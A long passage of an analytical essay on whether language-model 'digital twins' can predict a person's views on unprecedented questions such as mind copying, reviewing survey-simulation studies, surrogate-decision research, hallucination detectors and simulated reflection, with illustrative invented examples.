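The study has since appeared in *Nature* as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlations are still strong, including for unpublished experiments, and the predictions are about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the correlations are lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

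The published version also reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a high correlation can hide. For example, a model could correctly predict that the phrase "new people" makes the public stricter about copying than "backups" does, but predict a difference twice as large as the real one.

Models may also predict effects where there are none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a project by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 psychology and management studies with language models. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But where the human participants showed no significant effect, some models predicted one in up to 83 percent of cases. A model that nearly always predicts an effect will look accurate on any set of studies where most effects are real.

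Results for new products show the limits of these predictions more clearly. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) used language models to estimate how much consumers would pay for products and their features. According to the April 2026 revision, the estimates are sometimes comparable to those from human studies but often inaccurate. Some have the wrong sign, so the model predicts that people would pay extra for something they would accept only at a discount. Training the models further on earlier survey answers from real customers, known as fine-tuning, improved predictions about new features within the same product category. The researchers found no similar improvement for new product categories or for differences between groups of customers.

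In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a broader success with the same technique. They trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions came 36 percent closer to people's answers in completely unseen studies. Still, these were new studies of the kind that social scientists already run. The video feed on Ana's ward is like a new feature in a familiar category, but copying people is a new category, with no human answers from inside it to train on.

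### A pandemic the model had not read about

Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, came closer to testing predictions about an unprecedented event. They asked a language model whose training text ended in 2019 to answer questions about pandemic policies as American liberals and conservatives would. In most cases, the simulated groups differed in the same direction as real liberals and conservatives did after Covid arrived.

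The model can't have copied these answers, and in 2019 hardly anybody would have had a view about closing schools for months to stop a virus. So the result shows that people's reactions to a shock can sometimes be predicted from what they said before it. But Americans had argued for decades about vaccines, federal power and individual freedom, and a forecaster who knew both sides of those arguments could have guessed many of the reactions. In terms of de Font-Reaulx's formula, the pandemic affected things that people already valued.

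The researchers also already knew how the real disagreement had turned out when they ran the study. The direction of a difference is easier to predict than its size, since a coin toss gets the direction right half the time if two groups differ at all. The study also couldn't test predictions about individuals, because the model was imitating a typical liberal and a typical conservative.

### How well relatives predict

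Even a weak prediction from a twin might be useful if Ana's family would do no better. Medical researchers have tested relatives' predictions for decades, because doctors often have to ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have wanted. In the usual study, patients say which treatments they would accept in imagined emergencies, and a relative separately predicts their answers.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed this research in 2006. Their review, as described in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 19,526 predictions. Relatives were right 68 percent of the time. The figure has not changed much since. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100, across studies of patients with cognitive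 impairment.

Relatives' accuracy should be compared with a baseline, just as a model's should. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, while a relative of each predicted the choice. The relatives were right in 96 percent of cases, but 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting the drug would have been slightly more accurate.

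A statistic called kappa allows for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this scenario, 97.5 percent of patients and 97.5 percent of relatives said yes. If the two had answered independently, they would have agreed in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1 percent of cases. They actually agreed in 96.0 percent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another scenario, the patient could join a clinical trial with an adaptive design, which researchers adjust as results come in. This was probably the least familiar choice in the study, and kappa was −0.02, no better than chance.

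According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, the 2006 review found no significant improvement in relatives' predictions when they had discussed the subject with the patient beforehand, and relatives chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those appointed by law. *I Wish I Knew* adds that such conversations seem only to make relatives less likely to say that they don't know. Some smaller studies are more encouraging. In one from 1997, relatives predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team, which is close to what a twin gets from Ana's interview.

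We can't tell whether twins or families predict people better by comparing the relatives' 68 percent with the scores of Park and colleagues' twins on survey questions, because the questions and baselines were different. A fair comparison would give Ana's twin and her sister the same new questions.

The medical studies have the same gap as predictions about copied minds. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what she wants, so they compare a relative's guess with the patient's own immediate reply, given while she is well, to a description of a state she has never been in.

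### Models that stop in 1913

Researchers could test much larger jumps with models trained only on old text. A language model trained only on text from before 1914, for example, has no information about television. Researchers could ask it how people would react to a screen in every living room, then compare its prediction with how they actually reacted.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with training text that ends between 1875 and 1930. It measures them in bits per byte, which is roughly how much storage each character of a text needs if a program compresses the text using the model's predictions. A lower number means better prediction. The 1913 model, TypewriterLM, scores 1.24 on text from before its cutoff and 1.60 on later text, which is 30 percent higher. The increase is 41 percent for Talkie-1930, which is nearly twice as large, and 42 percent for Llama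 3.1, a modern model with a cutoff in 2023.

These numbers measure how well the models predict later writing, not people's views of later inventions. But researchers could use the same models to study how errors grow with novelty. They could ask the models about inventions that appeared five, twenty and fifty years after the cutoff and see whether the predictions get steadily worse or suddenly stop making sense.

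It would be hard to find human answers to compare the predictions with. Modern opinion polling only began in the 1930s, so there are no modern opinion polls of what people thought in 1913. When pollsters asked about television, they asked people who had grown up with cinema and radio. To test predictions of individuals' answers, researchers would have to rely on the few people who left enough letters and diaries to serve as a record and then wrote about the invention.

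It is also unclear whose view would count as correct. Someone from 1913 who heard television described would give an immediate reply, while someone who had owned a set for ten years would give a reply closer to an informed one, and the two might disagree completely. A small model trained on old books might also answer wrongly just because it is a poor model, or correctly because a modern preface was scanned into its training text along with a Victorian novel.

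An easier method is to tell a current model that its memory ends on a certain date and that it has never learned about anything that happened afterwards. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts of this kind. They may be useful for some purposes, but they don't remove the model's knowledge of later events. If a model told that its memory ends in 1913 correctly predicts that people would worry about children watching too much television, we can't tell whether it worked this out from the attitudes of the time or remembered it from later text.

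### What past success justifies

Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulations on questions where they have no human answers. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can already use simulations cautiously in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms, and that wider use may soon be possible as models improve.

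Anthis and colleagues list generalization, meaning accuracy in contexts outside current scientific knowledge, as one of five challenges that researchers still face. Another is what they call alienness, where a model gives humanlike answers by a process unlike the human one. In their example, researchers found that a very small language model used trigonometry to do a form of addition. This is a practical form of Kripke's problem. Ana and her twin could give the same answers to every question so far and still differ on later ones, because they reached those answers by different processes. Anthis and colleagues regard the challenge as tractable, and suggest modelling the underlying traits that produce people's answers and testing the results repeatedly.

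In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues criticize the usual practice, which they call "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that a model matches people on some questions, then use it in place of people on related ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues argue that this can't rule out systematic error, even if the model has never seen the questions and its errors are small.

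Suppose twins overstate nurses' support for a limit on copies by half a point and understate doctors' by the same amount. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between nurses and doctors is wrong by one point. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labeled data with 90 percent accuracy. When researchers used those labels in a further analysis, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

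For research that has to be right, they prefer statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones:

estimate = average of the twins' answers + average of (person's answer − twin's answer) among the people actually asked

Suppose the twins of 1,000 nurses give an average of 7.0 for limiting copies. Researchers then question 50 other nurses, who average 5.7 while their twins average 7.2. Those twins average 1.5 too high, so the corrected estimate is 7.0 − 1.5 = 5.5. The correction removes the twins' bias whatever its cause, provided the 50 are a random sample of the same population.

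The gain is small if the twins don't predict individuals well. According to Wang and colleagues, even with unlimited twins and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the most it can fall is 4 percent, which is like questioning 52 nurses instead of 50. The median correlation across their experiments was 0.028, which would reduce the variance by less than 0.1 percent.

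The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Hullman and colleagues also accept simulations for exploring ideas. They are right that a model's good record on some questions doesn't guarantee good predictions on others. But calibration requires human answers to the same question the model is predicting. Those answers exist for what Ana's colleagues would say about copying tomorrow, but not for what people would say after living among copies for thirty years. For the second question, the model's record on other questions is the only evidence testing can provide.

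### Extending the results to far novelty

Except for the pandemic study, the tests that compare predictions with human answers use questions only slightly different from earlier ones, and most of them measure averages. To predict how people would answer questions about copied minds, a forecaster has to guess how the errors grow as questions get stranger.

Reliability on unprecedented questions can't be extrapolated from the existing results, because they don't show a consistent trend. In Baltimore, the model did better on the newest questions than on the older ones, which would imply that predictions improve as questions become less familiar. The consumer research suggests the opposite, since the benefit of training on human answers disappeared in new product categories. Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios show that changing a few words can be enough to make a model's answers differ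 from people's. A question can also be new to the survey, to the model or to the person answering, and only the first two kinds of novelty are easy to measure.

For these reasons, the error on a far question could be much larger than any measured so far, so the measured errors are more useful as a minimum than as an upper limit. If twins do little better than a coin toss at predicting whether a particular person would buy fruit juice, it would be surprising if they did better at predicting whether she would permit a thousand copies of herself, unless nearly everyone gives the same answer.

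Researchers could close part of the gap now, because people can answer questions about copying even though nobody has been copied. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that would suit this. Researchers list every version of a question by combining its details. For example, ten numbers of copies, five kinds of consent and ten ways of paying for the copies' care make 500 versions. They register a model's predictions for all 500, then put a random 50 to people. Because those 50 were chosen at random, their average error is a fair estimate of the average error on the other 450, even if the model's training data covered some of the versions.

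If the researchers asked Ana several of the versions, they could also check whether her twin predicts her answers better than it predicts her neighbor's. This would test predictions of immediate replies to a far question, and if the researchers briefly explained the question first, it could test predictions of something like informed replies. It couldn't test predictions of the answers people would give once some of them were copies.

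## Detecting where the person's views end and the model's invention begins

Registered tests measure the average error over many people and many versions of a question, but they don't show whether a particular reply about copying draws on anything Ana said. A forecaster would like a sign that the model has run out of evidence about her and started inventing. Researchers have many ways to detect invented answers from language models, mostly using questions whose correct answers they already know.

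### Asking the same thing many times

Someone who knows a fact usually gives the same answer whenever you ask, while guesses tend to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a test. They sample several answers to one question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "there should be a limit" and "the law should cap the number" count as one. The measure is semantic entropy:

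H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is each group's share of the answers. Suppose Ana's twin answers the copying question ten times. Seven answers call for a limit, two say people may do as they like, and one says nobody should make copies. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten answers called for a limit, H would be 0.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the test to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. But an answer that the twin invents for Ana may not be arbitrary. If the twin calls for a limit ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero whether the limit comes from her interview or from a habit the model acquired in training.

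Models often repeat their errors when sampled again. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examined questions that models had answered with invented content. The share of these questions on which all the sampled answers agreed in meaning ranged from 39 percent on a set of ambiguous questions to 99 percent on financial summaries. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68 percent of the confident errors of instruction-trained models persisted through ten resamplings. The paper scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among answers the models gave with high confidence, using agreement between samples as the detector scored 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another.

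The same thing happens when a model imitates real people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave models 31 attributes of each of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, such as their country, income and personal values, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the people's own. They also asked GPT-5-mini every question three times for 1,000 of these people. Its answers varied between repeats only about 12 percent as much as real people's answers vary after allowing for the 31 attributes. The repeats agreed most often, 92 percent of the time, on how interested the person was in politics. The model's answers to that question also differed least from person to person, with "quite interested" given for 89 percent of them.

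High entropy is also hard to interpret. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that it shows that a model is uncertain but not why. The twin's replies may vary because the interview contained too little information, or because Ana herself is unsure, in which case a good twin's replies should vary too.

Later methods try to catch repeated errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) observes that a model can give the same answer every time, and so have zero entropy, whether the topic is common or rare in its training data. It uses the model's raw scores for words, before they are converted into probabilities. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other measurements, which raised the AUROC on its benchmark from 0.595 to 0.825. That is a large improvement, but it required knowing which benchmark answers were wrong, and nobody has that information for Ana's views on copying.

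### Other wordings and other models

BEACON measures, among other things, whether an answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased. This can catch some answers the model invented. If Ana's twin favors "a legal limit" on copies but opposes "a limit in law", the difference is unlikely to come from Ana's views.

Larger changes in wording are harder to judge, because they may change Ana's own answer. In the earlier invented example, she averaged 3 for "backups" and 8 for "new people", and an accurate twin's answers should change in the same way. A twin that answered 5 under all four wordings would look stable but be wrong about her under three of them.

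Changing the model but not the record avoids this difficulty. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked three successive versions of GPT-3.5 to rate, as men or as women would, how much harm various claims could do to particular groups. Between June and November 2023, the simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about two points. Men's real opinions are unlikely to have moved that far in five months. Likewise, if the twin's answer changes after a model update and the interview is still the same, the change came from the model. Current models may be steadier than these old ones, but an answer that stays the same across updates didn't necessarily come from Ana, because the model's default answer can also survive many updates.

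A forecaster can also compare models from different companies. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools the answers of several models and computes entropy over the whole pool, since one model may keep repeating an error that the others don't make. This works less well when the models share an error. In the earlier vaccine scenario, twins built on five different models would have given the same wrong answer. Models may also share errors about copied minds, since they were presumably trained on many of the same novels and philosophy papers. Disagreement is therefore more informative here than agreement. If three models are given the same interview and produce three different answers, at least two of those answers contain something that didn't come from Ana.

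### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the twin how sure it is, but this could mean either how sure Ana would be of her opinion or how likely she would be to give this answer. For example, it might be completely predictable that she would be unsure about copying.

A model's stated confidence also depends on the role it is playing. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models judged how relevant texts were while imitating people with different personalities. Imitating someone careless or anxious made them less overconfident. So a twin of a self-assured nurse may sound sure about copies only because it is imitating her usual confidence.

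Whether a model answers "I don't know" can depend on the prompt. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) compared people with simulated readers of science news. People answered "I don't know" to 24 percent of the questions, while the simulated readers never did, even when given personas. When the researchers explicitly offered the option, the simulated readers chose it 39 percent of the time. The number of times Ana's twin answers "I don't know" may therefore mostly reflect how the prompt offered that option.

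It may be more useful to ask the model, outside the role, what it would need to know about Ana. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) tests whether models can identify missing facts about a person that would influence a choice, and finds that larger models are generally better at it. A good model might reply that it needs to know whether Ana thinks a copy of her would still be her. An interviewer could then ask her, though she won't have a view yet if she has never thought about it.

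### Distance and internal signals

The distance between a new question and the model's training data is a poor guide to where a person's views end and the model's invention begins. Many people have written about copied minds, so Ana's question may be close to what the model has read and far from everything she has said. A program can measure the distance by turning texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and finding the training text nearest to the question. But outsiders rarely have the training data.

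How far a question is from Ana's record is more relevant and easier to measure. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this distance to choose which earlier answers from members of a Dutch survey panel to give GPT-5.4. With a person's profile and the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions, the model predicted 53.1 percent of answers exactly, compared with 52.1 percent with the profile alone. Similarity of subject is a limited guide to which opinions matter. Ana's quarrel with her managers over staffing might influence her answer about copies more than anything she has said about computers.

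*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) measured relevance more directly. Researchers interviewed homeowners about replacing windows and doors, then had them rate or rank marketing material and explain their answers. A language model scored from 0 to 4 how far each explanation could be traced to the person's interview. Each extra point was associated with a gain of about 0.03 in the accuracy of the digital twin's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score comes close to measuring where the interview stops being useful, but calculating it requires the person's explanation of the answer we are trying to predict. Even when the researchers gave the twins that explanation, the predictions were imperfect.

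The twin's explanation can't replace the person's. In the same study, twins tended to draw on what people had said in their interviews, while the people tended to react to what they were seeing or hearing. Ana's twin might cite her remarks about dependants, but Ana might not think of them when the telephone rings.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes a question and estimates whether the answer will be sound. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Slobodkin and colleagues found signs in 2023 that a model can represent a question internally as unanswerable and still invent an answer. *The Alignment Paradox* used a simpler signal, the small probability that a confident model still assigns to the words it doesn't choose. This signal's AUROC was 0.686 for one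 model and 0.732 for the other, well above the scores for repeated sampling but far from reliable.

An internal signal of familiarity would have to track whether the model has evidence about Ana's view of copied minds. The model is familiar with the topic and, after reading the interview, with Ana, but it may still have no evidence of her view. Researchers could train a probe to detect such evidence using cases where they know whether a twin's answer matched its owner's, but those cases would mostly concern hospitals, shopping and politics. Using the probe on questions about copied minds would assume that the signal means the same thing there.

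### Ranges based on past errors

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range based on how wrong earlier predictions were, without detecting which predictions are invented. Suppose Ana has answered 99 questions whose answers her twin also predicted. Researchers sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 2.1 points. If the twin predicts 6.0 for the next question, they report a range from 3.9 to 8.1. Ranges made this way contain the real answer at least 90 percent of the time, however bad the model is, because larger errors produce wider ranges.

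The guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this assumption fails when the distribution shifts. An unprecedented question is an extreme case, because somebody chose it for being unlike the others. The errors on the 99 questions about hospitals and privacy therefore provide no guarantee about the error on a question about copies.

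*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) develops a related method for estimating a population's average opinion. A researcher can easily generate thousands of simulated answers and get a tiny margin of error around the wrong average. In the paper's illustration, the true figure is 40 percent but the simulated one is 60 percent, and the interval no longer includes the true figure after about 18 simulated answers. The method tries different numbers of simulated answers on old questions with known results, and picks the largest number before the intervals start to miss too often. For yes-or-no questions, that number is roughly how many real respondents the model can stand in for.

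The guarantee also assumes that the new question comes at random from the same pool as the old ones. It holds only on average across questions, so the misses could still be concentrated on the strangest ones.

*SConU* (2025) adds a check that excludes a new question if the model's uncertainty about it is far from the usual pattern. This is a sensible precaution, but it may miss a default answer that the model gives confidently, because the uncertainty can look normal. If the check excludes the copying question, the forecaster learns that the answer has no guarantee. This is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the answer reflects Ana's views.

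### Taking the record away

A more direct test is to check whether Ana's record changes the answer. The invented numbers below illustrate how this might work, on a scale from 0 (strongly against allowing unlimited copies) to 10 (strongly in favor).

1. Ask the model the question twenty times with Ana's record. The average answer is 6.0.
2. Ask it twenty times with no record. The average is 5.9.
3. Ask it twenty times with each of fifty strangers' records, chosen for their variety. The fifty averages run from 5.7 to 6.1.
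4. Put the question to a sample of real people. Their answers run from 1 to 10.

The model gives nearly the same answer whoever it is imitating, even though people disagree widely. The 6.0 is therefore the model's default answer, even though it sounds like Ana each time. She might say 6, but we have no reason, based on her record, to expect it.

The test needs strangers' interviews because removing Ana's record without replacing it also makes the prompt much shorter, and the model may stop imitating anyone and answer as an assistant. A stranger's interview keeps the length and format the same. Averaging over repeated answers prevents the forecaster from mistaking random variation for an effect of the record.

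Removing only part of the record can show which parts matter. Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes for each question, which removed about half of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers that the attributes had explained. Deleting the three lines had about the same effect as replacing their values with "Not Recorded", so the main cause was the missing information, not the shorter prompt. When they withheld only the most influential attribute, the second became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. So if cutting Ana's remarks about children leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have used them in the original answer and relied on other parts of the record once they were gone.

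In Jia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of people's answers when it knew nothing about them and 53.1 percent when given the best record of them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), leaving out people's demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on how well models simulated changes in their opinions.

With little extra work, the forecaster can also check whether the answers collected for the test are consistent with each other. If the model predicts that the average person would answer 3, but its predictions for a representative group of individuals all fall between 5.7 and 6.1, at least one of these predictions must be wrong. Neumann and colleagues similarly checked whether a "neutral" rating fell between the simulated ratings of men and women. One model, Mistral-Large, failed this check on every divisive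 topic with every prompt they tried.

### When everybody agrees

Now suppose the question is whether people should be free to make copies in order to torment them. The model predicts 0.2 with Ana's record, 0.2 with no record, and between 0.1 and 0.3 with the strangers' records. Her record again makes no difference, but this time real people's answers all fall between 0 and 1, so a prediction of 0.2 is right for nearly anyone, including Ana.

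Unlike the first three steps of the test, the fourth can distinguish this case from the previous one because it uses human answers. It needs only a modest sample of people, which doesn't have to include Ana. Jia and colleagues found that models did best on questions where people's answers varied little, so the record probably contributed little to many correct predictions.

| Model's answers for different people | People's own answers | Likely explanation |
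|---|---|---|
| Close together | Spread out | The model is giving its default answer |
| Close together | Close together | People share a view, and the model is right if its average matches theirs |
| Spread out | Close together | The model is inventing differences |
| Spread out | Spread out | The record matters to the model, but perhaps in the wrong way |

On familiar subjects, researchers may know enough to run a rough check of a model without a new survey. Neumann and colleagues used harmless statements, such as "A circle is round", on which they expected men and women to agree, and claims about abortion, on which they expected men and women to differ. Of the seven models and versions they tested, four produced differences between men and women on both kinds of statement and three on neither, so none passed both checks. Nobody has similar expectations about who will disagree over copied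 minds, so the forecaster has to survey people.

### When the record matters too much

The last row of the table needs more care, because an answer can change with the record without accurately reflecting the person's views. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the 31 attributes explained about 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers, but between 2.4 and 3.2 times as much in the simulated answers. When predicting views on whether children should learn obedience, for example, GPT-5-mini relied heavily on how much the person valued following rules.

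The models' answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they were imitating. An ordinary regression using the same attributes reached 0.44, but it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

So if the strangers' records had produced answers from 2 to 9, the forecaster would know that the model had some rule for getting from a record to an opinion about copies, which might be that people who talk about family want a limit. The model could have invented this rule, and Ana's twin would still apply it to her every time. Only people's own answers about copying can show whether the rule is right.

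### Two people with the same record

Another nurse, Beth, could give the same interview as Ana, word for word, but oppose the thousand copies that Ana would allow. The model would receive the same prompt for both nurses, so it would assign the same probabilities to its answers. Entropy, stated confidence and the numbers inside the model would not distinguish the nurses, because the model computes all of these from the same text.

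A cautious detector could mark the answer as unreliable for both women. But if everybody who could have given this interview would allow the copies, the warning would be mistaken, even though the interview, the model and every signal could be exactly the same. No test that uses only the record and the model can tell these two situations apart. A forecaster needs either human answers to the new question or an assumption about how people's values extend to it.

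A language model has learned from millions of people, so it may have a good idea of how much people like Ana vary on familiar questions. Applying that to questions about copied minds means assuming that people will vary as they did on other subjects, or as they do when writing about copies in fiction, which is an assumption about how values extend to new cases.

Two people are unlikely to give identical interviews, but even people who share many attributes answer differently. The 31 attributes Suchecki and Florès used left about 81 percent of the variation in human answers unexplained. Some of that must be noise, such as careless answers, but even if noise made up half of all the variation, the attributes would explain only about 38 percent of the rest. A two-hour interview would presumably explain more, though *Synthetic Personalities* notes that no set of inputs ever fully captures a person.

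*SYN-DIGITS* (2026) offers a way to correct twins' answers to a question that no human has answered yet, and finds that success depends on "transferable structure". Roughly, the relationships among answers to the old questions must also hold for the new one. This assumption is plausible for the video feed on Ana's ward, since people who dislike cameras in one place tend to dislike them in another. It is much less plausible for choosing between ten strangers and a thousand copies, because the old answers are equally consistent with counting persons and counting lives.

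### A line or a gradient

Ana's views and the model's invention are usually mixed, even within one sentence. For example, her twin said that a thousand copies need looking after, so there should be a limit and someone to apply to. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately, by checking whether each of 25 other samples supports it, contradicts it or does neither. A forecaster could combine this with the record-removal test. Suppose the claim that the copies need looking after appears in 90 percent of replies with Ana's record and 40 percent with strangers' records, while "someone to apply to" appears in 70 percent of both. The first claim would then depend partly on her record, and the second apparently wouldn't.

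These percentages form a gradient, so anyone who wants a line has to choose a cutoff. But a record's influence doesn't always fade smoothly as questions become stranger. Ana's record is an excellent guide to which bay she would run to in a fire, whether the ward holds six patients or sixty. If a few words are added to the description to make some of the patients copies of each other, though, her record may give no guidance at all on how to count them.

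### What a complete brain would settle

A perfect emulation would remove the problem of Ana and Beth. If they would respond differently to the same call, their brains must differ or chance must play a part, and an exact emulation would include whichever it is. It would not need to rely on what nurses usually say.

Emulating Ana's brain would also make it easier to test whether she has an answer. Researchers could restart the emulation from the same state before every call, so it never remembered earlier calls, and try hundreds of wordings. They might discover that her answer depended almost entirely on whether the caller said "backups" or "new people". In that case, the emulation would have removed the uncertainty that came from the model, but Ana's own uncertainty would remain. The emulation also wouldn't show which of her replies expressed her values and which were mistakes, because Armstrong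 and Mindermann's argument applies even if we know everything she would do.

With anything short of an emulation, part of the answer would again come from the model rather than from Ana. A program that had to infer her opinions from a brain scan would be working from another record, and it would fill in whatever it couldn't read with its own defaults. A true emulation might still make up an opinion about copying on the spot, as people do when a caller asks them something unexpected, but it would make up the same opinion as Ana.

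## Extending the range by simulating explanation and reflection

An opinion Ana makes up on the phone is a poor guide to what she would think once she understood copying. Her digital twin could study the subject first. One program would explain how copying works and answer the twin's questions, another would argue that copies are like children, and a third would argue that they are like backups. After a hundred exchanges, someone would ask the twin for its opinion again.

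This seems to help because the model predicts a series of ordinary reactions instead of answering an unfamiliar question directly. There is no evidence of Ana's view on a thousand copies, but there may be plenty of evidence of how she reacts when a colleague corrects her, a manager dodges a question or a relative's story moves her. A model that predicted these reactions well might arrive at the view she would reach, much as a child who can add single digits can add long numbers one column at a time.

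### A person with unlimited time

Christiano's 2012 proposal takes this idea to its extreme by having an emulated person reflect for centuries. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *formalizing value extrapolation*, he explained that the person would have an unlimited computer and would probably begin by making a pleasant place to work and finding colleagues. The colleagues could be copies of the same person, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. The person would never have to answer before she was ready and could study for another century if she got stuck.

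The life as a whole is unfamiliar even if each day's work is familiar, so Kripke's doubts about extending a person's dispositions apply to it. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the person would have to organize a society of uploaded minds while keeping her own values from drifting. She might also create appealing companions and put the problem off forever. Christiano conceded that if he were in a clearly hypothetical situation, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. That is a problem for Ana's question, which is about how much people in software matter. Christiano later preferred a version that relies on people in the real world, who can pass the question on to others much like themselves.

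Another commenter objected that defining the answer exactly may not make it predictable. Suppose the AI receives only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short code from which nobody can recover the scan in practice. The code still picks out one brain, so the goal is as precisely defined as before, but the AI can't work out from it even that the person would disapprove of torture. Christiano answers that the AI could use the models that people already have of each other, or ask them. That would be enough for the question about torture, but for questions about copies the AI would be back to the guesswork that the simulation was meant to replace.

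### A hundred small steps

Suppose a model of Ana has a 98 percent chance of responding as she would at each step of her reflection. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of matching her at all of 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about two in a billion. The model would need to be right 99.9 percent of the time to have a 90 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

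No digital twin is close to that. On familiar survey questions, Park and colleagues' twins reached a relative accuracy of 85 percent in the 2024 version of the study and 92 percent in the current one. A survey answer isn't a step in an argument, but the chance of 100 faithful steps would be about one in 11 million at 85 percent per step and about one in 4,000 at 92 percent.

A slip doesn't always spoil the result, because the simulation may recover. At each step, let e be the chance that a faithful simulation goes astray, and c the chance that one that has gone astray returns to where Ana would be. In the long run, the simulation is faithful c / (c + e) of the time. With e = 0.02 and c = 0.2, that is 91 percent. With c = 0.02 it is 50 percent, and with no recovery it falls towards zero.

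Facts can provide this kind of correction. If the simulated Ana misunderstands what a copy costs to run, the next explanation can give her the figure again, and she ends up believing what the real Ana would believe. Firm values can do it too, because she will object to a proposal to torment the copies no matter what was said before. But if the simulation wrongly has her decide that copies are like children, there may be nothing to correct the mistake, because she will understand every later argument as an argument about children.

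The real Ana could also check the simulation. Suppose she reviews it after every ten steps and the researchers redo any block she rejects. About 18 percent of blocks will contain an error. If she catches nine in ten of those, about 2 percent of the blocks she accepts will still contain an error, and the chance that all ten accepted blocks are faithful rises from 13 to about 80 percent. Hall and colleagues' clipboard trick suggests that she would catch far fewer if the researchers showed her the simulated replies and asked whether they sounded right, so she would have to give her own reply first. By the ninetieth step, she could do that only if she had been through the previous eighty-nine herself, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

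Errors that all point the same way add up faster than random ones. Suppose each step introduces an error of 0.03 points between the twin and Ana on a scale from 0 to 10. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically total 0.03 × √100 = 0.3 points after 100 steps. If every error is towards the model's default answer, they total 3 points.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports such drift in groups of language models that discuss a question. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical account of group opinion, each member balances her starting opinion against what the others currently think. If a group starts with opinions between 3 and 5, nobody can end up outside that range. Some families of language models followed this rule, but others behaved as if pulled towards an anchor that was not their starting opinion, and they could leave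 the range. These models weren't imitating real people, but a twin with a hidden anchor at 8 might start where Ana starts, discuss copying at length and move to 8 for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

### Many possible Freds

Even a simulation without errors may not produce a single answer. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, Fred, would probably write different friendly AIs in different possible futures, though each future Fred would be a faithful continuation of the man alive today. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and notes that one can sometimes predict it, as when somebody has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. So the best possible forecast for Fred may be a probability for each AI he might write.

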